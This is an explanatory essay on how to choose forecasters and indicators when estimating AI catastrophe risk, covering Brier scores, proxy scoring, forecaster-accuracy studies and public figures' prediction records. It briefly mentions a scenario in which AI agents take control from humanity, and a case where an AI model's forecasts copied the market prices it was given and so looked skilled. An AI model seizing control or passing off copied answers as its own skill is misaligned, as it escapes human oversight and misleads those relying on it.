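# Choosing which experts and indicators to rely on when forecasting AI risk

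## What has to be chosen, and why it is hard

Forecasting AI risk means estimating how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some severe harm by a given date. This harm, called the target event, might be human extinction or a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's population. Governments, AI companies, funders and safety researchers use such estimates to decide how much to spend on prevention and when to hold a system back. They have to make these decisions before anyone can check the estimates, so they choose whom and what to rely on by indirect signs, such as a forecaster's past accuracy or a curve of AI test scores.

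The choice matters because the estimates differ so widely. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, people whose earlier tournament forecasts, mostly on geopolitics, were among the most accurate. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3% (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Well-known individuals give much higher estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99%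 from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton calls numbers of this kind "a wild guess".

Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts answered several versions of the risk question for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. So a reader should check that the event, date and condition match before comparing two numbers. But the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight on the same question.

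A safety team or a funder also has a dozen charts of computing power, investment, test scores and so on, but none gives a probability of catastrophe. Michael Dickens writes in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* (2025) that on most questions he reads the combined forecast on Metaculus or Manifold Markets, two public forecasting sites, and more or less believes it. He found no combined forecast for existential risk that looked reliable.

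### Judgements, methods and indicators

People who ask "what should we rely on?" may have three different things in mind.

A judgement is a probability that a person or group reaches by thinking about the question. Others can adopt it but cannot reproduce it.

A method is a procedure that somebody else could run to turn inputs into a forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, for example, estimates how much computation the human brain performs and projects when AI developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. It gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Later analyses with newer trend data gave dates near 2030, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models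 drafted most of that report, and its human authors checked it.

An indicator is a measurement that people watch because they expect it to change before the target event happens. It has no forecasting accuracy until a person or a method bases a forecast on it.

A familiar chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, combines all of these. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The measured length is an indicator. Fitting a line through the points is a method, and the 2025 fit that Sarma and colleagues cite shows the length doubling about every seven months since 2019. The belief that a model able to do a month's work unaided would be dangerous is a judgement, and the chart contains no evidence about it. People who say they rely on the METR chart are usually relying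 on all three.

It helps to assess each part of the package separately because each needs a different check. One can score a person's past answers but cannot inspect the intuition behind the next one. One can run a method on older data and change its assumptions one at a time, although Sarma and colleagues find that independent researchers have seldom done this for the influential AI forecasting models. Some inputs to those models, such as the brain's computing capacity, are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Formal risk models, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm and put a probability on each, have similar problems. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers without defining it, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what the phrase should mean.

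An indicator can pass every check on how it is measured and still be of little use for judging risk. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals of how AGI timelines are moving, and specific predicted years as weak ones. These ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, but not how well it predicts.

All three are proxies, because no forecast of AI-caused extinction has ever been scored against a known outcome, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to do the scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between questions that resolve cleanly but have a doubtful bearing on the risk and questions that plainly bear on the risk but may take decades to resolve. It recommends a portfolio of both, which seems right, but this leaves open how much good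 answers to the first kind should count towards trusting answers to the second.

### Scoring a forecast

The standard tools for scoring forecasts come from fields where outcomes become known. A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a question that will later be settled. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some studies add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

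If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected Brier score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25. Honest forecasts therefore score best on average, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The q(1 − q) part depends only on how uncertain the question is. It is large for toss-ups and tiny for near-certainties, so two equally skilled people can have very different scores if they answered different questions.

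Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes", Anna might give 20% to every question, while Ben gives 40% to 50 questions, including all 20 that turn out "yes", and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anna's forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Her Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.12, where lower is better.

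Anna's 20% is the base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event occurs. It is often a good starting point. In a 2023 post about the tournament, the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated one for large natural plagues from centuries of records, getting about 25% per century, or about 20% from 2023 to 2100. There is no agreed set of comparable cases for extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can learn anything about losing control of a superintelligent system from the candidates people have tried, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution.

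Scores also do little to distinguish between forecasters when events are rare. Suppose that by 2100 AI has not caused human extinction. The 0.38% forecast gave survival a probability of 0.9962, and the 3% forecast gave it 0.97. The ratio of the two, known as a likelihood ratio, is 1.03, so someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the lower one by only 51 to 49.

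A long record on other rare events would not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine forecaster F, who always states the exact true probability, and forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G on the Brier score. The number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in accuracy does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and a rough calculation brings the number down to about a hundred thousand. That is still far more than the 172 questions in the tournament, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that no forecaster's record can show whether they overstate one-in-a-million risks.

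Forecasters who make the opposite error and ignore extreme events are hard to catch too. Current metrics do not penalise them enough, according to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). With the Brier score, this is because the worst possible result on one question is 1, whether the event someone gave 0% was a rain shower or a world war. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, has no such limit, so a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then happened receives an infinite penalty. But this encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% does better to state something near the top of the range, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

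### Scoring a warning

An indicator can be judged right or wrong only after someone sets a threshold above which a reading counts as an alarm. The same is true of a probability, which becomes an alarm when it reaches the level at which a team has decided to act, say 5%. Each case is then a correct alarm, a false alarm, a missed event or a correct non-alarm. The figures here are invented and assume 1,000 cases and a base rate of 1%.

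| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 hits | 99 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 891 correct rejections |

This warning rule catches 9 out of 10 real events (its sensitivity) and goes off in 99 out of 990 non-events, or 10% (its false-alarm rate). Both figures are respectable, but only 9 of the 108 alarms come before a real event. Any alarm that sometimes goes off falsely will be wrong most of the time if the events are rare enough. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a real event from 1% to about 8%. Whether 8% justifies acting depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

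No AI catastrophe has happened, so the "event happens" column is empty and sensitivity, which would be zero divided by zero, can't be calculated. The other column fills slowly, because an alarm raised in 2026 about a disaster by 2050 can't be counted as false until 2050. In practice, researchers use smaller and more common events, such as cyberattacks or failed safety tests. They can calculate sensitivity for those events, but they still have to judge whether a rule that catches cyberattacks would also catch a loss of control.

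### The chain of inference

Suppose a funder goes with the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their records. The funder is then committed to three claims:

1. The sign (here, a place among the top scorers of earlier tournaments) goes with accuracy on past questions.
2. Those past questions resemble questions about AI.
3. Short-run questions about AI resemble the long-run risk.

A specialist's reputation, a trend line and a benchmark chart all depend on the same chain of claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

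A sign of reliability may correlate with past accuracy by luck. If 1,000 people each predict ten yes-or-no events by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will get all ten right and appear skilled. Indicators can mislead similarly, because many measures of AI have risen every year and so will appear to have predicted the last advance.

Forecasting skill in one subject may also not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor joke that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe it. AI is closer to geopolitics than alien landings are to elections, but how much closer is disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters have forecasting skill without knowledge of the field, that AI researchers have the reverse, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to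 give each group. Methods that work in one field can also fail in another. Extrapolation, known in this case as Moore's law, worked well for computer chips for decades, but partly because the industry adopted the curve as its planning target. Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. That success doesn't support extrapolating AI test scores unless AI companies are also using the trend as a target.

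Using accuracy on short-run AI questions to judge forecasts of long-run risk is the step with the least evidence behind it. Someone could be excellent at extrapolating trends, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a certain exam by next year, and have no insight into whether people will keep control of systems far more capable than today's, which depends on things exam results don't measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that counts anything beyond five years as long-term, listed as an open question whether forecasters who are well calibrated over short and medium spans are also well calibrated over long ones. The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserve trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 questions to resolve, reports that accuracy was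 not associated with any particular view of the long-run risks.

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock favour, is one attempt to score forecasts before the outcomes are known. Organisers split proven forecasters into two teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer, so feedback on a question about 2050 arrives within days. This should encourage effort and reduce noise. But it measures agreement among forecasters, so if they all share a mistake about AI, they will still score well.

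Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from problems like these that governments should not base policy on extinction probabilities. Their case is strong against the precise numbers but weaker as a reason to stop choosing between sources, since a funder who ignores every estimate still has to divide a budget, and the division will fit some views of the risk much better than others. A more modest response is to discount the superforecasters' record. If each claim in the chain has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, then all three hold about a third of the time. Otherwise, the record is uninformative about extinction. That is not a reason to adopt the specialists' 3%, because their extinction forecasts have no record behind them either.

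## What predicts a forecaster's accuracy

A funder who relies on superforecasters to estimate AI risk assumes that people who scored well on past questions will score well on new ones. Psychologists have tested this assumption, along with dozens of other ways to pick good forecasters. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) gathered 89 correlations between forecasters' features and their accuracy, and sorted the features into five families: past accuracy, closeness to the consensus, behaviour while forecasting, disposition (mental ability, thinking style and personality) and expertise.

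Most of the data come from two tournaments organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The first ran from 2011 to 2015. One of its research teams, the Good Judgment Project, selected the original superforecasters by taking the top 2% of its forecasters at the end of each season. The second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, ran in 2018 and 2019.

### What a correlation is worth

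Most of these studies measure accuracy by a Brier score relative to other people's scores on the same questions, so that nobody gains by picking easy ones. Higher Brier scores mean larger errors, and Atanasov and Himmelstein keep that direction throughout, so a negative correlation means that more of the feature goes with smaller errors. Intelligence, for example, has a correlation of −0.27, so people who did better on intelligence tests tended to forecast better. Past accuracy has positive correlations because it is also measured by Brier scores, and past errors go with future errors.

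Leaving out past accuracy, the median correlation is 0.20 in size. Squaring it gives the share of variance explained, which is only 4%. There is a more useful translation for someone choosing between people. If the feature and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, the person who looks better on the feature is also the more accurate of the two with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the size of the correlation. With r = 0.2 this comes to 56%, against 50% for a coin toss. The same feature is worth more when there are many candidates. The top scorer among 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the feature, and so can be expected to be half a standard deviation better than average in accuracy.

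The correlations in the table are comparable because Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated them all on the same 515 Good Judgment forecasters (about 400 for the tests and self-ratings). If a feature came from the forecasts, they measured it on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The last column applies the formula above.

| Feature | Correlation with error | Chance of picking the better of two |
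|---|---|---|
| Error on other questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Distance from the consensus | 0.60 | 70% |
| Average size of updates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Number of updates per question | −0.32 | 60% |
| Intelligence tests | −0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge test | −0.10 | 53% |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | −0.10 | 53% |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 50% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

### Past accuracy

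Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) draws the same conclusion from earlier studies. But the correlation between past and future accuracy varies a lot. It was 0.75 in an earlier random split of the Good Judgment questions, but 0.37 and 0.44 when researchers compared people's ranks in one season with their ranks in the next. In prediction markets, where traders are scored by their earnings, the season-to-season correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlation was 0.36 among volunteers and 0.54 among paid online workers.

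Some of this spread depends on how far apart in time the questions were. Two random halves of the same questions cover the same months, so a person who was paying attention in those months does well on both. A year later, some have lost interest. The number of questions matters too. The competition's volunteers answered 14 each on average, and the paid workers answered 55.

So how long does a record need to be? The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool for designing exams, gives an estimate. Call the correlation between scores on two equivalent sets of questions the reliability, r. A set k times as long then has reliability

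kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The random halves that gave a reliability of 0.75 contained about 21.5 questions per person. A record of five questions is 0.23 times as long, so its reliability is (0.23 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.77 × 0.75), or about 0.41. Ten questions would give 0.58 and a hundred would give 0.93.

A reliability of 0.41 is the correlation between two five-question records, both of which contain a lot of luck. The expected correlation between a person's score on five questions and their score on another 21 is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, √(0.41 × 0.75), or about 0.55. This is about twice the correlation between intelligence test scores and forecasting accuracy. A short record is weak evidence that someone is a great forecaster, but it can still be a better guide than the alternatives.

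The formula assumes that each question measures skill equally well, that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, that skill doesn't change, and that the people being compared differ as much in skill as the original group did. Real records violate all of these assumptions to some degree, and forecasts about AI often violate independence badly because many of them depend on the same underlying pace of progress. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, researchers split the questions into halves by the date they resolved, not at random. Paid workers answered about 27 questions in each half, for which the formula predicts a reliability of 0.79, but the researchers found 0.54. Starting from that figure, the reliability of a five-question record would be 0.18, so 0.41 is probably optimistic for a record used to predict later performance.

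*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) examines how well forecasters' accuracy could be predicted as questions in that competition resolved. Before any had resolved, intelligence tests, thinking-style questionnaires, a knowledge quiz and demographic facts together accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy among the volunteers and 11% among the paid workers. After the first 20 questions had resolved, past performance was already the more important predictor. After 80, all the information together accounted for between 34% and 57% of the differences among volunteers, depending on how the researchers adjusted for the difficulty and timing of forecasts.

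For AI risk, it would be most useful to know whether forecasters who are accurate in the short run are also accurate in the long run. The best-known figures are from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a roughly two-decade study of political experts. The correlation between experts' calibration on short-term and long-term questions was 0.53, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.44. The correlations between experts' performance inside and outside their own specialty were 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination.

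These correlations give some support for using a forecaster's track record on one subject or time span to predict their accuracy on another. Calibration has the higher correlations in both comparisons, perhaps because it depends on a person's general level of confidence, which probably carries over between subjects and time spans. But Tetlock's long-term questions had to resolve during his study. His 0.53 correlation is between shorter-term and longer-term forecasts, both covering far less time than a forecast about 2100.

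### Closeness to the consensus

Proxy scoring is a way to compare forecasters before any questions have resolved. It replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the consensus, which is some average of everyone's forecasts. A person's proxy score is the squared distance between their forecast and the consensus, averaged over questions. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so the consensus is usually more accurate than most of the people in it, and people whose forecasts are close to it tend to be close to the truth.

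Proxy scores predict accuracy well. In the Good Judgment data, they correlated at 0.60 with error on other questions. The correlation was still 0.52 when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only each person's first forecast on a question, and scores based on first forecasts are available within days of posing the question. In a smaller study, 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health, five times each at three-week intervals. Proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with error on the same questions. Across all 462 ways of splitting the events into groups of five and six, the average correlation between proxy scores on one group and error on the other was 0.44. In another analysis, which compared pairs of forecasters, the person with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on new questions in about 65% of pairs, which is what the formula above gives for a correlation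 of 0.45.

However, all of this depends on the crowd being right on average. To see why, let q be the true chance of an event, c the consensus and p one person's forecast. The part of the expected Brier score that this person controls is (p − q)². Since p − q is the same as (p − c) + (c − q),

(p − q)² = (p − c)² + 2(p − c)(c − q) + (c − q)².

The term (p − c)² is the proxy score, and (c − q)² is the crowd's squared error, which is the same for everybody. The middle term multiplies the person's departure from the crowd by the crowd's error. If the crowd is too high on some questions and too low on others, and these errors are unrelated to the person's departures from the crowd, the middle term averages out to zero. Ranking people by proxy score then gives the same order as ranking them by true accuracy.

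If the whole crowd errs in the same direction, the middle term doesn't average out. Suppose the consensus is 10% on every question in a set where the true chance is 30%. Carla always says 12% and Deniz always says 30%. Carla's proxy score is (0.12 − 0.10)² = 0.0004 and Deniz's is 0.04, so Carla looks a hundred times better. But Deniz's real error is zero, while Carla's is (0.12 − 0.30)² = 0.0324. Every forecast between 10% and 50% is closer to the truth than the consensus is, yet the proxy score ranks all of them below a forecaster who repeats the consensus. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the crowd makes the same error on each one.

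This could easily happen with AI, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and AI specialists gave low probabilities to benchmark results that then occurred. The algebra may also explain why proxy scores are less good at identifying the best forecasters, even in ordinary tournaments. The best forecasters depart from the crowd in the right direction, and proxy scores penalize them for it. In the study with 175 people, proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

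Another weakness of proxy scores is that anyone who can see a consensus can copy it. *The copier line* describes a dispute over whether AI models had overtaken superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. The model would have earned an excellent proxy score against those prices whether or not it could forecast. People in the Good Judgment data worked independently, unlike those who discuss AI risk in public.

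Some methods try to correct for shared error. Surrogate scoring does this with a statistical model of the crowd's bias, and across 14 data sets it was slightly better than proxy scoring at picking the top forecasters. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from the economist Drazen Prelec, people give their own answer and predict what others will answer. The method favours answers that are more common than people predicted, so a well-informed minority's answer can be chosen, and it does well on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. Both methods replace the assumption that the crowd is right with assumptions about how people form beliefs, and for a question like AI extinction there are no outcomes to check those assumptions against.

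### Behaviour

Good Judgment forecasters could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed. Those who made larger revisions tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.45), while those who revised more often tended to have smaller ones (−0.32). Re-entering the same number had almost no correlation with error on its own (0.03). In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues found a stronger correlation for frequency (−0.49), using different seasons of the same project. A typical good forecaster would go from 30% to 34% to 31% as news came in, while a typical poor one would leave the forecast at 30% for two months and then jump to 80%.

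This is partly because the project scored forecasts for every day a question was open, carrying each person's last forecast forward until they changed it. Someone who read the news every week would therefore gain on someone who didn't, even without special insight. Results from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition support the idea that effort accounts for much of it. Among volunteers, Himmelstein and colleagues found that the number of forecasts a person made predicted later accuracy better than their past scores did, until about 40 questions had resolved. Paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in each session, so they differed less in effort, and for them past scores were the better predictor from the start.

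How often a forecaster updates is hard to use as a sign of accuracy on long-range questions. A researcher who has given the same probability of human extinction from AI for five years may not be paying attention, or may have seen no evidence that should change it.

Other signs of effort had mixed relationships with accuracy. People who deliberated longer made smaller errors (−0.30), but those who attempted more questions did worse (0.25 in the group of 515), perhaps because they gave each one less attention. People who chose to complete an optional training module did better (−0.21), and the researchers argue that most of the difference came from the training itself. However, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyzed the data behind an earlier finding that training and teamwork improve forecasters. It estimated each person's underlying ability and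 reached different conclusions after controlling for other variables.

Written reasons are probably more useful for judging people who talk about AI, because essays and interviews often give reasons but seldom a series of updated probabilities. Researchers analyzed the text of tournament forecasters' explanations in two datasets. Explanations that mentioned comparison classes (similar cases and how they turned out) were associated with smaller errors (−0.18 and −0.32). So were explanations that weighed opposing considerations (−0.20 and −0.28) and, more weakly, longer explanations (−0.12 and −0.22). A focus on the past was weakly associated with smaller errors (−0.13), and a focus on the future with larger ones (0.09 and 0.21).

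I would be tempting fate to read an essay on AI catastrophe with these numbers as a checklist.

An author who thinks the event has no precedent has few comparison classes to cite and has to write about the future. The direction of a correlation also changes between subjects. Another text analysis found that uncertain wording was associated with better accuracy on a public forecasting site but worse accuracy in company earnings forecasts.

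Coherence is easier to carry over because it doesn't depend on the subject. Forecasts are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Somebody who gives 10% to human extinction from AI by 2050 and 5% to human extinction from any cause by 2100 is incoherent, whatever the outcome. In a study of 75 forecasters, scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated at −0.50 with forecasting error, and scores on a 9-item version at −0.39. These correlations are high for something that can be measured before outcomes are known, although the sample was small and the forecasts covered only 11 questions.

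### Disposition and expertise

The ability tests in these studies mostly involve numbers and patterns. Number-series tests, which ask for the missing number in a sequence, correlate with error at −0.15 to −0.34. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, correlates with error at −0.15 to −0.28. *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics* (Leech, Yagudin and Grilo, 2023) reports that about half of new participants have already seen the test's original three puzzles, so it may be losing its value.

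Questionnaires about thinking style are weaker predictors of accuracy. Actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, had correlations of −0.10, −0.15 and 0.00 in three samples. In a well-known 2005 study, Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many, and found that foxes were better calibrated, with a correlation of at least 0.3. In the Good Judgment Project, the same trait had a correlation of 0.09 or less, which was not statistically significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein think the trait may still be predictive for subject experts, but they point out that once a questionnaire is well known, people learn which answers make them look good.

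Atanasov asked 30 Twitter users which of four features was most closely tied to a forecaster's accuracy. Fewer than 20% chose the right answer, the size of the forecaster's updates, while 40% chose open-mindedness.

Scores on political knowledge tests correlate modestly with forecasting error, between −0.10 and −0.20 in most samples. Credentials have weaker correlations. Education's correlation with error was −0.13 among the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's volunteers and −0.03 among its paid workers, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree. The h-index measures a scientist's publications and citations (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Its correlation with error was 0.00 in one life sciences study and −0.15 in another. Physicians working on a clinical trial were no better than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work (0.09, not significant).

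People's opinions of their own and each other's expertise are poor guides to accuracy. Good Judgment forecasters who rated themselves as experts on one set of questions did so on other sets too, with a reliability of 0.97, but these ratings had no correlation with accuracy. Experts' rankings of each other also predict performance poorly, according to earlier work cited by Leech and colleagues. Fame may be a warning sign, since Tetlock's experts were more overconfident the more often governments, businesses and the media sought them out (a correlation of 0.33). This concern may apply to the people whose extinction estimates appear in news articles, because nearly all of them are well known.

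Knowledge may still matter despite these results. Forecasters in these tournaments could look things up, and the questions ranged so widely that nobody was a specialist in most of them. The results are evidence against using a degree or a citation count to choose between two people who both know enough to understand the question, but they provide little evidence about people who don't.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also put the features into a single regression that drops those adding too little to the prediction. Without past scores, the regression gave the most weight to how close the first forecast was to the consensus, then to how far that forecast was from 50:50, then to the updating measures. It gave very little weight to intelligence and none to political knowledge, open-mindedness, education or self-rated expertise.

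### A one-hour test

Finding superforecasters the original way takes about nine months and a hundred questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, presents a test that takes an hour and, according to the abstract, explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. That would make it a far better predictor than any single feature above except past accuracy, but this depends on what the 75% measures.

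The test in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. One task checks for denominator neglect, the tendency to see 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10. In another, people revise a probability in light of new evidence. Each forecasting question is about a future quantity, and people answer with five increasing numbers that together describe how likely different values are.

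*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analysed the cognitive tasks separately, using data from the same project. In a pilot, 170 people from Facebook took tests that produced 20 scores and forecast 15 quantities, such as economic figures. In the main study, 1,194 people took the same tests and forecast 36 quantities. The overall test score correlated with forecasting error at −0.71 in the pilot and −0.67 in the main study. The full set of tests took about 103 minutes, but scores from a 17-minute selection still correlated with error at −0.61 in the pilot.

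A correlation of 0.67 corresponds to 45% of the variance in raw accuracy, the scores people actually got, luck included. The abstract of the Forecasting Proficiency Test doesn't specify whether its 75% refers to raw accuracy or to latent accuracy, a statistical estimate of the stable skill behind those scores. A post on the blog Telling the Future, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, gives lower figures for what seems to be an earlier version, about 40% from the cognitive tasks alone and more than 60% with the forecasting questions included.

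The 75% figure more plausibly refers to latent accuracy. No test can predict luck, so the share of raw variance a test explains can't exceed the reliability of the accuracy scores. If 36 questions in this project are as reliable as Good Judgment's were, that ceiling is 83% by the Spearman–Brown formula. To explain 75% of raw variance, a one-hour test would then have to capture nine-tenths of the stable differences in forecasting skill. That isn't impossible, but the test will probably explain less than 75% of the variance in people's scores on the next few dozen questions.

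Even 45% is much more than the ability tests explained in the tournaments. Averaging many tests reduces noise, and extrapolating a quantity is much like completing a number series. The participants also came from the general public, so they probably varied more than tournament volunteers. The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so it would help less in choosing among AI researchers or professional forecasters, nearly all of whom would do well on it. If such a group varied half as much on the test as the public does, the standard correction for restricted range would reduce the correlation from 0.67 to about 0.41. A third of the superforecasters who took the full test scored below the 75th percentile, so a cut-off there would have excluded them.

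### Short questions about politics and economics

Atanasov and Himmelstein discuss how to choose forecasters for a public tournament on existential risk, with some questions lasting a hundred years. They expect measures of closeness to the consensus to be the most useful, followed by measures of behaviour. They expect intelligence and knowledge tests to be moderately useful and credentials to be of little use. Past accuracy drops to last because too few questions resolve early on. This ranking is their judgement, since nobody has data from a tournament that long. A shared error about AI would distort closeness to the consensus more than any other feature, so coherence and the quality of a forecaster's reasons probably deserve more weight in this tournament than in an ordinary one.

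The correlations come from conditions very different from those of AI risk forecasting. Half of the Good Judgment questions lasted 81 days or less, and the average in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition was 68 days in one season and 87 in the other. A question about extinction by 2100 lasts more than 300 times as long as the median Good Judgment question. Tetlock's experts are the main exception to these short time spans, but they were forecasting politics. Almost all the questions were about geopolitics or economics, though a few studies covered medicine and public health. The participants also knew they would be scored, which is rarely true of people who give a probability of AI catastrophe in an interview.

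## How to read one person's record of AI predictions

Past accuracy is the best known sign of a good forecaster, but few of the people whose AI estimates appear in the news have tournament scores. They are more likely to have a list of AI predictions that came true. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a well-known case. His *What 2026 looks like* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT came out, gave a year-by-year scenario for AI up to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled history of the years since.

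Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and, with Alexander and others, wrote a second scenario, in which AI agents become able to take control from humanity. If the first scenario showed skill at forecasting, the second deserves more attention, though how much more depends on how much one person's correct predictions can tell us about that skill.

### Why "she called it" is weak evidence

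Many predictions are so vague that people decide what counts as a hit only afterwards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, made seven predictions for 2024 and gave himself seven out of seven. A critic he asked to assess them gave him 3.25. One prediction was that there would be no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but it did introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The prediction's wording allowed two readings. Marcus counted a hit because he had named GPT-5 as the yardstick, while the critic counted a miss because they considered reasoning models a massive advance.

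The gap between graders can be much larger. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86% for his predictions. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, puts the accuracy of the same predictions at 7%.

People also remember hits and forget misses, or the reverse if they dislike the forecaster. Luu mainly examines Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic. A Reddit user's list of Zitron's failures included a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out because it could hardly have been false. To avoid picking only failures, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without specifying right or wrong ones, read the posts behind them and dropped any that were unfalsifiable. Zitron still did badly on the remaining predictions.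 In November 2024, for example, he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025.

A correct prediction may be luck if enough people were guessing, even if it was specific and nobody cherry-picked it. Suppose 1,000 people each name the year in which some milestone will arrive, choosing at random among ten equally likely years. About 100 will be right. Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have real insight and name the right year half the time. Then about 10 of these 20 will be right, along with about 98 of the other 980. Someone who was right has a 9% chance of being one of the insightful 20, up from 2%. If everybody also predicts a second, unrelated milestone, someone who gets both right has a 34% chance of being one of the 20, and for three out of three the chance is 72%. A few correct predictions can therefore be good evidence of insight, provided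 the milestones are unrelated.

Milestones in AI seldom are. Suppose a forecaster answers n questions whose results all have the same variance, and any two results have a correlation of r. The variance of the average result is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single one. With m independent questions it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent questions:

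m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

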